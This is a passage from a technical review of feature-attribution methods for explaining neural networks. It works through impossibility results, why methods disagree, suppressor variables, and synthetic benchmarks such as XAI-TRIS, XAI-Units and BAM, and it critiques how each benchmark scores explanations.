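The theorem is a worst-case result. It proves that misleading pairs exist within the class but doesn't show how common they are, so how much it should worry a practitioner depends on how often trained networks behave like $f_2$. Other papers sometimes overstate the theorem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which argues that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, cites Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. In fact, Integrated Gradients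 satisfies both, and the theorem concerns the consequences for methods that do.

One response to the theorem is to drop an axiom. Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue that completeness and the zero-score rule for irrelevant features are too restrictive. They keep only linearity and build attributions from functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside. In one version, for two features between 0 and 1, the score of $a$ is the model's output averaged over all values of $b$. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for attributing the outputs of language models to their internal components, is neither complete nor linear. It uses scores only to compare components, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and a component on its own always scores zero. The theorem therefore does not apply to it, but this does not show that its scores are informative, since random numbers are also neither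 complete nor linear.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extended the negative results beyond complete and linear methods. It considers the set of functions the model could be, given what the user already knows and the prediction being explained. It defines an explanation as informative if it narrows this set to a less complex one, where complexity is how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

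If the user knows that the model is linear, the gradient and the prediction together identify it completely. If the model can also have tiny, steep wiggles around a straight line, the gradient at one point reflects only the wiggle, and Günther and colleagues prove that it is no longer informative. Their proof takes the candidate model that best fits the random labels and bends it in a tiny region around the input until its gradient matches, without changing its values at the labelled points. The candidates that match the gradient can therefore fit the labels as well as the full set could. Related arguments show that SHAP scores are uninformative for decision trees in general, but informative for trees of limited depth. Gradients become informative again when the user knows that the model's slopes and curvature are small.

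Taken literally, this means the guarantees exist mainly for simple models, and the contribution methods cannot be told apart on linear models, which are the simplest case. But I don't think this proves that explanations of large networks are uninformative.

The result depends on what the user knows beforehand, and a network trained in the ordinary way is unlikely to be an arbitrary differentiable function. Günther and colleagues suggest two remedies. The developer can disclose how smooth or simple the model is, or attest that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

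### Disagreement as a difference in target

If different methods answer different questions, much of their disagreement may not be error at all. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, make this case for neural networks on tabular data. They sort methods into four groups by what the scores measure:

- The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure how sensitive the output is to small changes.
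- Gradient times input and LRP approximate contributions relative to a fixed reference, usually zero.
- Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT measure contributions relative to a reference that the user chooses.
- Expected Gradients and DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over many references, measure contributions relative to the average prediction.

They illustrate the groups with a network trained on 2,000 examples of the rule $Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \text{noise}$, where $X_2$ has a mean of 2. If the network has learned the rule perfectly, then for a case with $X_2 = 2$, the gradient for $X_2$ is 1 and gradient times input gives 2. Integrated Gradients with the mean as its reference gives 0, because this value of $X_2$ is exactly average. A ranking by size could put $X_2$ near the top or at the bottom, depending on the method, and each score would be correct for what its method measures.

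Koenen and Wright also repeated the comparison on COMPAS, the dataset of criminal defendants on which Krishna and colleagues had found widespread disagreement. They saw the same disagreement when they ranked the features of each defendant, but when they followed one feature across all defendants, the methods that measure contributions correlated highly. They conclude that different references cause most of the disagreement.

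That conclusion goes further than their evidence. Correlation across cases ignores any constant shift or rescaling of a feature's scores, so it removes much of the reference's effect. Their simulations also contained no interactions or correlated features, as they acknowledge. With an interaction such as $ab$, using the same reference does not reconcile the methods. At (2, 3) with a reference of zero, occlusion gives each feature a score of 6, while Integrated Gradients gives each a score of 3.

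The idea that methods have different targets can still cover such cases, if the targets include how a method treats joint effects. Wang, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretations*, distinguish necessity from sufficiency. A feature is necessary if the output falls without it, and sufficient if it can produce the output alone. They tested only nonlinear models, because they did not expect most methods to differ on linear ones, and found that no method was best on both criteria.

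Their example is a model that computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and ignores a third feature, with all three features equal to 1. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ is necessary for an output of 1, but each is sufficient. One method might rank the features $x_3, x_2, x_1$ and another $x_1, x_3, x_2$. If a test sets features to zero from the top of each ranking, the output stays at 1 for two steps and drops to 0 at the third in both cases, so the methods tie even though the first ranks the irrelevant feature highest. If the test starts from all zeros and restores features in the same order, the output reaches 1 at the first step for the ranking that starts with $x_1$ and at the second step for the other.

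## Synthetic data in which the informative features are known

Proofs and small functions show that attribution methods can give different results, but not which method does better on a trained network. Judging that requires ground truth, which researchers can get by generating the data themselves. They choose which features depend on the target, train a model on the generated examples, and check whether each method gives its highest scores to the chosen features.

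Because this ground truth describes the data and not the model, a method can lose points either because its scores misrepresent the model or because the model relies on features outside the ground truth. Some models have to rely on such features to predict well.

### Suppressor variables

Most of this work uses a definition of feature importance from *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021). A feature may count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, which means that knowing its value changes the probabilities of the target's values. The definition does not depend on a model, so whoever generates the data knows which features may count as important.

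Suppressor variables fail this definition even though good models use them. Take a target $z$ that is either 1 or −1. One sensor records it with noise $\eta$, and a second sensor picks up only the noise:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta, \qquad f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z$$

On its own, $x_2$ is useless for predicting $z$, but subtracting it from $x_1$ removes the noise. The best model therefore gives $x_2$ a weight of −1 and predicts $z$ without error.

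If $z=1$ and $\eta=2$, the inputs are 3 and 2 and the output is 1. Because the model is a weighted sum, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value all give (3, −2) when zero is the reference input and replacement value. The suppressor gets two thirds as much credit as the informative feature, with the opposite sign. If the second sensor recorded only half the noise, the model would need a weight of −2 on that sensor to cancel the noise, and the plain gradient would rank the suppressor first.

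The conditional Shapley value, which fills in absent features based on the known ones, still gives the suppressor $x_2$ some credit because $x_2$ is informative once $x_1$ is known. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the attributions are about (0.82, 0.18).

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a more general version of this example, in which the two noise terms are only partly correlated. The plain gradient, LIME and both versions of SHAP assign importance to the suppressor, $x_2$. The correct formula for Integrated Gradients does too, but the one in the paper contains squared features, which cannot be right for a weighted sum. Pixel flipping, which removes features and measures how much the model's error grows, also assigns importance to the suppressor.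 A removal test would therefore raise an explanation's score for highlighting $x_2$, while the data-based key would lower it.

A few methods give the suppressor a score of exactly zero. One is the linear activation pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example, this covariance is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. The methods that succeed all use the distribution of the data as well as the model. Using the distribution is not enough, though, because the conditional Shapley value also uses it and gives the suppressor a nonzero score.

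The 2021 paper describes a model that diagnoses a disease from a physiological marker. The marker's normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. The model is more accurate when it subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees sex listed as important may then wrongly conclude that it is linked to the disease.

### XAI-TRIS

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended this approach to nonlinear problems. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels and contains one or two tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris, on a noisy background. A model has to sort the images into two classes. There are four tasks:

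| Task | Difference between the classes | Can a weighted sum of pixels solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left, or an L near the bottom right, added to the background | Yes |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes in the same places, but multiplied with the background | No, because the shape changes how much its pixels vary and not their average |
| Moved and rotated | A T or an L added anywhere in the image, in any of four orientations | No, because no pixel has a fixed meaning |
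| XOR | Both shapes in every image, either added or subtracted; the signs match in one class and differ in the other | No, because each pixel alone has the same distribution in both classes |

Each task comes with three backgrounds. The first is white noise, in which every pixel is independent. The second is the same noise after heavy blurring, which correlates neighbouring pixels. Background pixels just outside the shape then act as suppressors, because a model can use them to estimate and remove some of the noise under the shape. The third consists of greyscale photographs from ImageNet.

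Clark and colleagues generated 40,000 images for each of the twelve combinations. They trained a multilayer perceptron (a network of fully connected layers) and a convolutional network on every task, and logistic regression on the linear one. For each task, they adjusted the strength of the shape relative to the background until the models reached at least 80% accuracy. Average test accuracy ranged from 85.8% to 100%.

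They then ran sixteen attribution methods, mostly with default settings. These included LIME, LRP, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient and four approximations of the Shapley value. For comparison, they used four uninformed baselines: random scores, the image itself with negative values set to zero, and two edge filters, Sobel and Laplace, which mark places where brightness changes abruptly.

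#### Scoring the maps

The earth mover's distance treats an importance map as a pile of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape it into the true shape. If $s$ is the map and $F^+$ the set of true pixels, the score is

$$\mathrm{EMD} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{OT}(s, F^+)}{\delta_{\max}}$$

where $\mathrm{OT}$ is the cost of the cheapest rearrangement and $\delta_{\max}$ is the distance between opposite corners of the image. A near miss costs less than credit on the far side of the image. Importance mass accuracy is simpler, because it is the share of all credit that falls on true pixels:

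$$\mathrm{IMA} = \frac{\sum_{i\in F^+} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

Clark and colleagues added this metric because a model may need only some of the true pixels. A map that assigns all its attribution to one corner of the T still scores 1, as does one that covers the whole shape.

Both scores can be compared between methods on one task, but a drop from one task to another may reflect only a smaller target. In the linear, multiplicative and XOR tasks, the two shapes cover 512 of the 4,096 pixels, so a map that gives every pixel equal importance gets an importance mass of about 0.125. The moved-and-rotated task uses a single, thinner shape of 64 pixels, and the same map gets about 0.016. Blurring the shapes' edges raises both figures somewhat.

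#### Results

No method was best overall. The ranking changed with the task, the background and the type of network, and scores varied more on the nonlinear tasks than on the linear one. Correlated backgrounds lowered the scores in most cases, as expected if methods assign importance to suppressors. The drop in importance mass was clearest on the moved-and-rotated task.

The type of network made little difference on the linear task but a large difference on the other tasks. Explanations of the convolutional network scored higher when the shapes moved, while those of the perceptron did relatively better when the shapes stayed in place. Both networks had passed the accuracy threshold, so a user choosing between them on accuracy would not have known that their explanations differed.

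PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which extend the activation pattern to neural networks, are supposed to ignore suppressors. They did well on the linear task and on XOR, where both shapes appear in every image at fixed positions. They did worse when the shapes moved, as expected of methods that learn an average pattern from the data. LIME produced almost nothing useful on the full-size images but did better on an 8-by-8 version of the benchmark. This looks more like a problem with default settings than with the method itself. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), which reuses XAI-TRIS to test a new method, avoids this problem by tuning every method's settings on validation images.

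On correlated backgrounds, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the attribution methods in the moved-and-rotated and XOR tasks. For the perceptron on moving shapes, it beat all of them.

This is partly because the correlated background is very smooth and the tetromino has fairly sharp edges, so an edge filter finds the shape easily. The shape also has to be strong for the networks to learn the harder tasks. On correlated backgrounds, it makes up 2% of the mixture in the linear task and 37.5% in the moved-and-rotated task. Clark and colleagues advise caution about the moved-and-rotated task for this reason.

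The Laplace filter would produce the same map for an untrained network, so it doesn't explain the trained one. Its success means a high score in these settings is no evidence that a method has extracted anything from the model. Without the four uninformed baselines, readers could have taken the same scores as signs of moderately good explanations.

The four tasks in XAI-TRIS differ in how visible the shape is, how large it is and whether it moves, as well as in the kind of rule the model has to learn. XAI-TRIS therefore supports the claim that rankings do not carry over from a linear task to a nonlinear one, but its results cannot show that nonlinearity alone caused the change.

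#### Later work on edges and correlations

*Feature salience* (2026) tested whether attribution methods respond to visually prominent structures in general. It trained networks on three versions of an image task: one without watermarks, one with a translucent watermark linked to the class, and one with the watermark unrelated to the class. The attribution methods behaved much like edge filters. They also gave the watermarks far less credit when the images encoded bright areas as small numbers instead of large ones. The paper concludes that prominence drives attributions more than learned associations do. But the arithmetic of some methods partly explains the encoding result. Any method that multiplies by a feature's distance from zero will give less credit to a watermark whose pixels are close to zero, even if the method represents the network's slopes perfectly.

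In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested whether preprocessing could remove the suppressors. They applied five transformations that reduce or remove correlations between pixels, then retrained the networks on the 8-by-8 images. Three brought average scores on correlated backgrounds nearly to the white-noise level, although the gains varied by method and network. The other two, Cholesky whitening and partial regression, helped less.

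The transformations ranked differently in their mathematical analysis of the two-feature example. Only partial regression removed the suppressor from the optimal model, while the three transformations that worked best on images all left it with a nonzero weight. They note that partial regression's success does not extend to more features. Even so, the mismatch makes it uncertain whether the higher scores on images came from weaker suppression or from some other change in the retrained networks.

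### A tabular benchmark with three tasks

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, compares five methods on tables of 20 columns, most of which are pure noise. The rule behind the data assigns a score to each of three classes, adds random noise to the scores and labels each row with the class that scores highest:

- In the linear task, each class score is a weighted sum of the first five features.
- In the sparse nonlinear task, the scores are $\sin(x_0)+x_1^2$, $\;x_2x_3+x_4$ and $\cos(x_0+x_1)+x_3^2$.
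- In the interaction task, they are $x_0x_1+x_2$, $\;x_3x_4+x_5$ and $x_0x_3+x_1x_4$.

In the linear task, a feature's true attribution for a given row is its weight times its distance from the mean. In the sparse and interaction tasks, it is the slope of the true class score with respect to the feature, times the feature's value. For each task, Katakam generated 5,000 rows with each of four random seeds, trained a ReLU network each time, and scored the explanations of correctly classified test rows. With seed 42, network accuracy was 92.1% on the linear task, 85.1% on the sparse task and 84.0% on the interaction task.

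The paper also proposes one of the five methods. AGOP-IxG is gradient times input with a filter. It collects the gradients $g_i$ of all $n$ training rows into a matrix, the average gradient outer product:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^{T}$$

It keeps only the main directions of this matrix, dropping those in which the output rarely changes across the dataset. It then multiplies each gradient $g$ by the resulting matrix, $M_K$, and scores feature $j$ as $(x_j-x'_j)\,(gM_K)_j$, where $x'$ is the mean of the training data.

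The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's scores and the ground truth. The figures in brackets show how much higher that average is than the average for gradient times input, the simplest of the five methods.

| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 (+0.186) | 0.516 (+0.116) | 0.534 (+0.103) |
| LIME | 0.696 (+0.175) | 0.358 (−0.042) | 0.230 (−0.201) |
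| SHAP | 0.642 (+0.121) | 0.511 (+0.111) | 0.466 (+0.035) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 (+0.038) | 0.403 (+0.003) | 0.432 (+0.001) |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |

LIME falls from second place to last. Its straight-line approximation suits a rule that is a weighted sum, but it can represent squares and products only very close to the input. Nonlinearity has a large and clear effect here, and it puts the more elaborate method at a disadvantage.

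Part of every method's decline comes from the metric. The truth gives exactly zero to every feature that plays no part in a class score, which creates a long tie, while most methods give noise features small unequal scores. Even if such a method orders the real features perfectly, its rank correlation cannot exceed

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{1-\frac{t^3-t}{d^3-d}}$$

where $d=20$ is the number of features and $t$ the number tied at zero. On the linear task $t=15$, so the maximum is 0.76. A class score in the sparse task involves only two or three features, which lowers the maximum to between 0.52 and 0.62, and in the interaction task it lies between 0.62 and 0.70. SHAP's 0.511 on the sparse task is thus nearer its maximum than it looks. LIME's collapse is much too large for this to explain.

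#### Why Integrated Gradients gains most on the linear task

In the table, the lead is 0.038 on the linear task, then 0.003 and 0.001 on the others. One would expect a lead of zero on the linear task and larger leads on the others, because Integrated Gradients and gradient times input are identical on a linear model.

The model, however, was a ReLU network, and it had not learned a pure weighted sum. Gradient times input assigned 29.9% of its credit to the noise columns, compared with 24.5% for Integrated Gradients, 17.2% for LIME and 16.0% for SHAP. Gradient times input uses the slope at a single point, while the other three combine many evaluations of the network. Fitting noisy labels probably made the network uneven, and averaging smoothed this out. If so, the other three methods lead on the linear task because they are less affected by overfitting in the network, which has little to do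 with how they handle a nonlinear rule.

On the nonlinear tasks, the answer key favours gradient times input because Katakam computed it with the same formula. Suppose the class score is $x_2x_3+x_4$, with $x_2=1$, $x_3=2$ and $x_4=1.5$. The key gives these features 2, 2 and 1.5. Integrated Gradients from zero would give 1, 1 and 1.5, because it splits the product between its two factors. It would therefore rank $x_4$ first and score lower, even for a network that had learned the rule perfectly. The formula cannot be the whole explanation, since SHAP also splits products and still leads by 0.111 on the sparse task. Scoring the same attributions against a second key, built by applying Integrated Gradients to the true class scores, would show how much the formula matters.

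The lead of 0.038 may also be partly due to chance. Across the four seeds, the standard deviation was 0.061 for Integrated Gradients and 0.048 for gradient times input. Katakam doesn't report the difference seed by seed, which would be more informative because both methods explained the same networks.

Another problem affects all five methods. A label depends only on which class score is highest, so adding the same amount to all three scores leaves every label unchanged. Training can therefore recover the differences between the scores but not the scores themselves. In a network that classifies perfectly, a high $x_2x_3$ might lower the score for the first class, even though the true score for that class doesn't contain the product. An explanation that correctly showed this effect would score lower on the test.

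#### The leading method and its author

AGOP-IxG has the highest rank correlation on all three tasks. Its inventor designed the tasks, and they suit it well because the same few columns matter throughout the dataset, so a filter based on the average gradient can suppress the rest. On the linear task, it assigned only 6.6% of its credit to noise columns. If the network did use those columns for some rows, the filter hid a fault in the network, and a test of faithfulness should penalize the method for that. Katakam acknowledges that credit to noise columns may be correct for misclassified rows and excludes those rows from the scoring, but a network can also use noise on rows it classifies correctly.

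The second half of the study uses real data, where the method no longer scores best. Katakam averaged each method's scores over all the training rows to rank the columns of two datasets, Adult Income (104 features) and Credit Card Default (23 features). He then replaced the top-ranked 5% to 50% of columns with their means, retrained the network, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. A lower area means that the columns a method ranked highest mattered more to the network's accuracy.

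| Method | Adult Income | Credit Card Default |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Gradient times input | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
| LIME | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| SHAP | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |

All five methods nearly tie in the retraining test on Adult Income and Credit Card Default. AGOP-IxG comes last on Adult Income and third on Credit Card Default, where LIME, the weakest method on the nonlinear synthetic tasks, comes first. Katakam attributes the change to the fact that AGOP-IxG is meant to explain single predictions, while the retraining test evaluates one feature ranking for the whole dataset.

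The test also could not separate the methods well, because removing columns lowered accuracy only slightly. Dividing the areas by the range of 0.5 gives an average accuracy of 79% to 80% on Adult Income, down from 81.5% before any removal, and 75% to 77% on Credit Card Default, down from 77.4%. For four of the methods, accuracy on Adult Income rose slightly after the first columns were removed. Other columns evidently carried much of the same information, so the near-tie is weak evidence that the five methods are equally good.

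### Turning up nonlinearity with a dial

Separate tasks always differ in several ways at once. In *Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability*, Crabbé, Curth and colleagues (2022) instead changed the rule gradually and kept everything else the same. They studied models that estimate how much a treatment would help a particular person. In their terms, predictive features change the effect of the treatment, while prognostic features influence the outcome whether or not the person is treated. A good explanation of the estimated effect should credit only the predictive features.

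Crabbé and colleagues took real features from four datasets, on cancer patients' gene expression, twin births, news articles and a causal-inference competition, and simulated the treatments and outcomes. Each part of the outcome followed the rule

$$\mu(x) = (1-\omega)\,\alpha^{T}x + \omega\,\chi(\alpha^{T}x)$$

where $\alpha$ is a set of random weights, $\chi$ is one of ten nonlinear functions, and $\omega$ is the dial. At $\omega=0$ the rule is a weighted sum, and at $\omega=1$ it is fully nonlinear. They trained five kinds of neural-network estimator, explained them with Integrated Gradients, and measured the share of credit that went to the predictive features. Those made up about 40% of the columns, so credit spread evenly would score about 0.4.

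As this setting increased, the share of credit that went to the correct features fell for every estimator, and more went to prognostic features. The ranking of the estimators did not change. The S-learner, a single network that takes the treatment as one more input and has no separate components for treated and untreated people, was always the worst.

Correct credit may have fallen because the estimators learned the harder rule less well, so the fall does not show that Integrated Gradients works less well on nonlinear models. Even a faithful explanation will score poorly if the estimator confuses the two kinds of feature. This is not a flaw for the study's own purpose, which was to compare estimators.

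An appendix comes closer to comparing attribution methods by repeating the experiment with SHAP, feature ablation (a form of occlusion) and feature permutation, which shuffles a feature's values between people. SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave nearly identical results, ablation did slightly worse, and permutation did much worse. The gap between SHAP and Integrated Gradients did not widen as nonlinearity increased.

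This is unsurprising given the form of the rule, which applies the nonlinear function to a single weighted sum within each group of features. For a model that has learned $\chi(\alpha^Tx)$ exactly, the slope for feature $i$ is $\alpha_i$ times a factor shared by the whole group. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients from zero therefore both divide credit within the group in proportion to $\alpha_i x_i$, however high the dial is set. The metric then sums the credit for all predictive features, which hides any disagreement about how to divide it among them. The test would be much harder for the methods if the dial gradually added products of separate features and the metric compared individual scores.

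### When the model uses other features

The main objection to all these benchmarks is that they judge explanations by which features are informative in the data, while the model may use others. Clark and colleagues concede in *XAI-TRIS* that a network may rely on only some of the tetromino's pixels, and that an explanation highlighting only those would be equally correct. To address this, they use metrics that put little or no penalty on leaving out informative pixels, and they explain only models that predict well.

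These answers address a model that uses too few features, but not one that uses additional features. High accuracy doesn't rule out the second case. In the two-sensor example, the only weighted sum that always recovers $z$ uses the suppressor, which is not in the key, so a faithful explanation is more certain to disagree with the key as the model improves.

A stronger reply, from Wilming, Budding and colleagues, is that people read explanations as statements about the world. When a method highlights a brain region in a model that predicts a disease, researchers will discuss the region as a correlate or even a cause of the disease. Giving credit to a suppressor misleads these readers, even if it describes the model faithfully.

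This argument supports the benchmarks as tests of scientific discovery, but not as tests of faithfulness. For debugging a model, an answer key based on the data can be wrong. If a hospital recorded some patients' sex incorrectly, the diagnostic model from the earlier example would subtract the wrong normal level and make mistakes. An engineer looking for the cause would need an explanation that identified sex as important.

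The definition also works poorly for features that matter only in combination, as *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out. In the XOR task in XAI-TRIS, for example, each shape is added half the time and subtracted half the time in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the class. Taken literally, the definition would leave the task with no important pixels. Clark and colleagues describe their key for this task as equivalent to the definition, but it depends on a broader rule, stated elsewhere in their paper, that also admits features associated with the target by construction.

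Loosening the definition to cover features that become informative alongside others would include the XOR pixels, but also suppressors. Neither is associated with the target on its own, but both are once another feature is known. Separating the two requires knowing how the data were produced, which the author of a synthetic dataset knows but someone studying real data usually does not.

The alternative is to derive the ground truth from the trained model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) does this for a network with three input features, each taking values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. It lowers one feature by one step and defines that feature's true importance as the resulting change in the network's output. Every altered input is still valid, so the test avoids out-of-distribution inputs. The test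 also remains meaningful if the network has learned the wrong rule.

On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the plain gradient scored 0.980, Integrated Gradients 0.642, KernelSHAP 0.601 and LIME 0.560. The gradient was almost certain to score highest, because the answer key measured importance by the change in output over a very small step, which is close to the slope times the size of the step. If the key had measured the effect of setting a feature to zero, occlusion with a replacement value of zero would have matched it exactly.

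## Models built or altered so that the right answer is known

Even when researchers generate the data, they cannot be sure which features a trained network will use. They can address this by controlling the model too. Some set the weights of a small network by hand, so they know the role of every feature. Others cut connections in a trained network, so they know which features cannot affect its output, or scramble its weights, so they know the explanation should change.

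Researchers who build or alter a model can know which features it uses, but they still have to choose how to divide credit between features that act jointly. In the benchmark of hand-built networks below, that choice determines which methods score best.

### Hand-built networks

Programmers use unit tests to check one small piece of software at a time. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, apply the idea to attribution methods. Their software pairs each synthetic table of data with a network whose weights it sets directly, and each pair isolates one behaviour:

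- In the weighted-sum unit, the network adds up weighted features.
- In the interaction unit, an on–off feature determines the weight of a continuous one.
- In the conflict unit, an on–off feature cancels a continuous one.
- In the pertinent-negative unit, a feature changes the output when its value is zero.
- In the uncertainty unit, some features add the same amount to every class score, which leaves the class probabilities unchanged.
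- In the shattered-gradient unit, a tiny change in the input can change the slope abruptly.
- In the AND and OR units, the network computes a logical rule.

Take an interaction unit in which the continuous feature $x$ has weight 1 when the switch $c$ is 0 and weight 3 when $c$ is 1. For $x=2$ and $c=1$, the output $M(x,c)$ is 6. Lee and colleagues calculate the expected scores by setting the features to zero in a fixed order, $x$ first:

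$$\phi_x = M(2,1)-M(0,1) = 6-0 = 6, \qquad \phi_c = M(0,1)-M(0,0) = 0-0 = 0$$

The switch always scores zero under this rule because it has no effect once $x$ is removed. But turning it off while $x$ is present would cut the output from 6 to 2. The Shapley value averages over both orders of removal and gives 4 to $x$ and 2 to the switch, which the benchmark counts as an error.

In the conflict unit, Lee and colleagues remove $c$ first. Suppose $x=2$ has weight 1 and $c=1$ cancels it, so the output is 0. Removing $c$ raises the output to 2, and then removing $x$ returns it to 0. The expected scores are therefore 2 for $x$ and −2 for $c$. The hand-built network's slopes are zero when the features conflict, so gradient-based methods assign both features a score of zero.

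The order of removal matters a great deal in these two examples. Each pair below gives the score of $x$, then of $c$:

| Unit | Expected scores if $x$ goes first | Expected scores if $c$ goes first | Gradient-based methods | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | (6, 0), used by the benchmark | (2, 4) | (6, 0) | (4, 2) |
| Conflict | (0, 0) | (2, −2), used by the benchmark | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |

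The gradient-based methods match the expected scores exactly whenever $x$ goes first, and the Shapley value lies halfway between the two columns. Reversing the order in either unit would therefore reverse which of them does better.

#### Which methods pass which units

Lee and colleagues ran each unit five times with 1,000 test rows. The units had ten features, except the conflict unit, which had twenty. The table gives the mean squared difference between each method's scores and the expected scores on the hand-built networks.

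| Method | Weighted sum | Interaction | Conflict | Pertinent negative | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 11.899 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| Shapley value, by sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
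| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
| LIME, with plain linear regression | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.000 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

All six methods are right on the weighted sum, as the theory predicts. Lee and colleagues attribute the errors of LIME and KernelSHAP on the nonlinear units to linear approximation, but KernelSHAP's errors more likely come from evaluating too few combinations of features. Linear approximation cannot fully explain them, because KernelSHAP's regression returns exact Shapley values on any model if it evaluates every combination. It should then match the sampling method, whose error on the conflict unit is about an eighth as large.

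The pertinent-negative unit is meant to test whether a method gives credit to a feature that is informative because its value is zero. Lee and colleagues use the example of a heart rate of zero, which is highly informative about a patient. But they define the expected score as the change in output when the feature becomes zero. A feature that is already zero therefore has an expected score of zero, so a method passes by giving it no credit.

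Most of the expected scores are calculated with zero as the reference input. Integrated Gradients with the data mean as its reference would therefore fail the test even on the weighted-sum unit, although its scores would be correct relative to the mean. The AND and OR units are an exception because their features take only the values −1 and 1. For these units, Lee and colleagues divide the change in output equally among the features that would have to flip.

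The shattered-gradient unit has no expected scores. It measures how much an attribution changes after a small change to the input, and lower is better. Shapley sampling scored 0.825, while Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and gradient times input all scored 1.896. A large change can be correct. The slope of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-100)$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $x=100$, so a method that reports slopes must report that jump. Gradient times input is harder to justify, because at $x=100.01$ it assigns the input a contribution of about 100 when the output is 0.01.

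The uncertainty unit exposed a software fault. Any credit given to the features that cannot affect the probabilities is wrong, whatever the reference input. DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on these features, while every other method gave them no credit. Lee and colleagues traced the error to Captum, a popular software library, which applied a normalisation step to the class probabilities instead of to the scores from which the network computes them. Applying the step to the scores reduced the error to zero. On real data, the fault could easily have been mistaken for ordinary disagreement between methods.

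### Pairs of models that rely on different features

Hand-built networks are tiny. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) uses full-size image networks instead, but the known answer is only which of two models relies more on a feature. Its benchmark, BAM, has 100,000 images, each with an object such as a dog or a backpack pasted into a scene such as a bedroom or a bamboo forest. Each of the ten object classes appears equally often in each of the ten scene classes.

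They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then checked that each relied on the intended part of the image. Without the pasted objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the level of guessing, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. When grey replaced the scenes, the scene network's accuracy fell to 9.8%.

An attribution method should therefore give the object more credit in the object network than in the scene network. Yang and Kim scale each map from 0 to 1 and subtract the object's average score in the scene network from its average in the object network. A method can't do well by scoring every pixel zero, because its difference would also be zero. Grad-CAM had the largest difference of the pixel-scoring methods. Guided backpropagation, a version of the plain gradient that discards negative signals at each ReLU during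 the backward pass, changed little between the two networks.

Yang and Kim also tried to vary the importance of one object in steps. They trained ten scene networks, pasting a dog into every image of one scene class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. The dog becomes less useful for telling classes apart as more classes contain it. When they removed the dog from images of bamboo forests, accuracy fell by 14 to 21 percentage points in the first six networks and by at most 2 in the other four. Because the networks form roughly two groups, the high correlation between Grad-CAM's scores and these drops is weaker evidence than it would be if the drops had formed ten separate steps.

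The other two metrics test for false positives, meaning high scores for unimportant features. One measures how often the scene network's explanation scores a pasted object lower than the part of the scene it covers. Randomly chosen regions meet this condition about half the time. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best, although the plain gradient had done poorly in the comparison between networks.

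For the remaining metric, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until it barely changed any of the network's class scores. An explanation passes if the average credit in that region changes by no more than 10% when the dog is added. All methods except Grad-CAM and the plain gradient failed on over 80% of the images. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input both multiply by the pixel values, so they tend to give credit to a highly visible patch.

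Some of these failures may be unfair. A patch can leave the output unchanged because some of its pixels raise the class score and others lower it by the same amount. A faithful explanation would then give those pixels large positive and negative scores that cancel. Yang and Kim kept only the positive scores, so their test would count this explanation as a false positive.

### Regions that cannot affect the output

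Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, obtain a firmer answer by cutting connections. They start from an existing test that arranges four photographs of different classes in a 2-by-2 grid and measures how much of the positive credit for a class falls on its own photograph:

$$L_i = \frac{\text{positive credit in photograph } i}{\text{positive credit in the whole grid}}$$

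A map that spreads credit evenly scores 0.25. The weakness of this test is that a network may use one photograph as evidence for another's class. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, fur in one photograph may raise the network's score for the breed in the other, and a faithful method should give that fur credit.

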